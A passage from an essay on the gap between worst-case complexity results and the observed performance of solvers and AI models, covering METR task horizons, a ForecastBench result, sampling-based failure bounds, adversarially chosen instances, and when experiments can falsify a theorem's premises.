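Most of METR's tasks involve software, and no program can decide in general whether another program does what it should. But the time estimates come from people who did the tasks, so bounded agents can do them. A 50% success rate is also far from a guarantee. If a model had an independent 50% chance of success on each of five tasks, it would complete all five about 3% of the time.

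Similarly, exact Bayesian inference is intractable in general, yet AI models can now probably forecast world events about as well as the best people. The team behind ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with elite human forecasters, reached this conclusion in July 2026.

This is a relative result, like a regret bound. It compares the models with people who also have limited time, and does not show how far either group is from an ideal Bayesian forecaster.

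### Samples, adversaries and premises

A solver's past success supports a bound on its failure rate only for instances drawn in the same way. If a solver finishes 10,000 independent scheduling problems from one airline without a failure, then by the 3/n rule its failure rate on that airline's problems is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The rule gives no bound for another airline, or for the same airline after a merger. Collections of industrial formulas aren't random samples, because engineers often rewrite problems that solvers cannot handle.

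A low failure rate gives little protection if an adversary picks the instances. Someone who wants to stall a scheduling service could submit requests that contain a pigeonhole formula. The service can stop the solver after a fixed time and use a default schedule that its designers have proved safe, just as the pump controller shuts down when its network is too complex.

Experiments can show that a theorem's premise is false for a particular system, though they cannot refute a correct theorem. Many theorems assume that an agent chooses optimally given its beliefs, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not do so with minimal reasoning. Similarly, theorems that predict an equilibrium among low-regret learners do not apply to a language model whose regret grows linearly against its opponents.

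Practical experience can also mislead theorists. For decades, nobody found a 3-SAT algorithm fast enough to contradict ETH, and many researchers took this as evidence that none existed.
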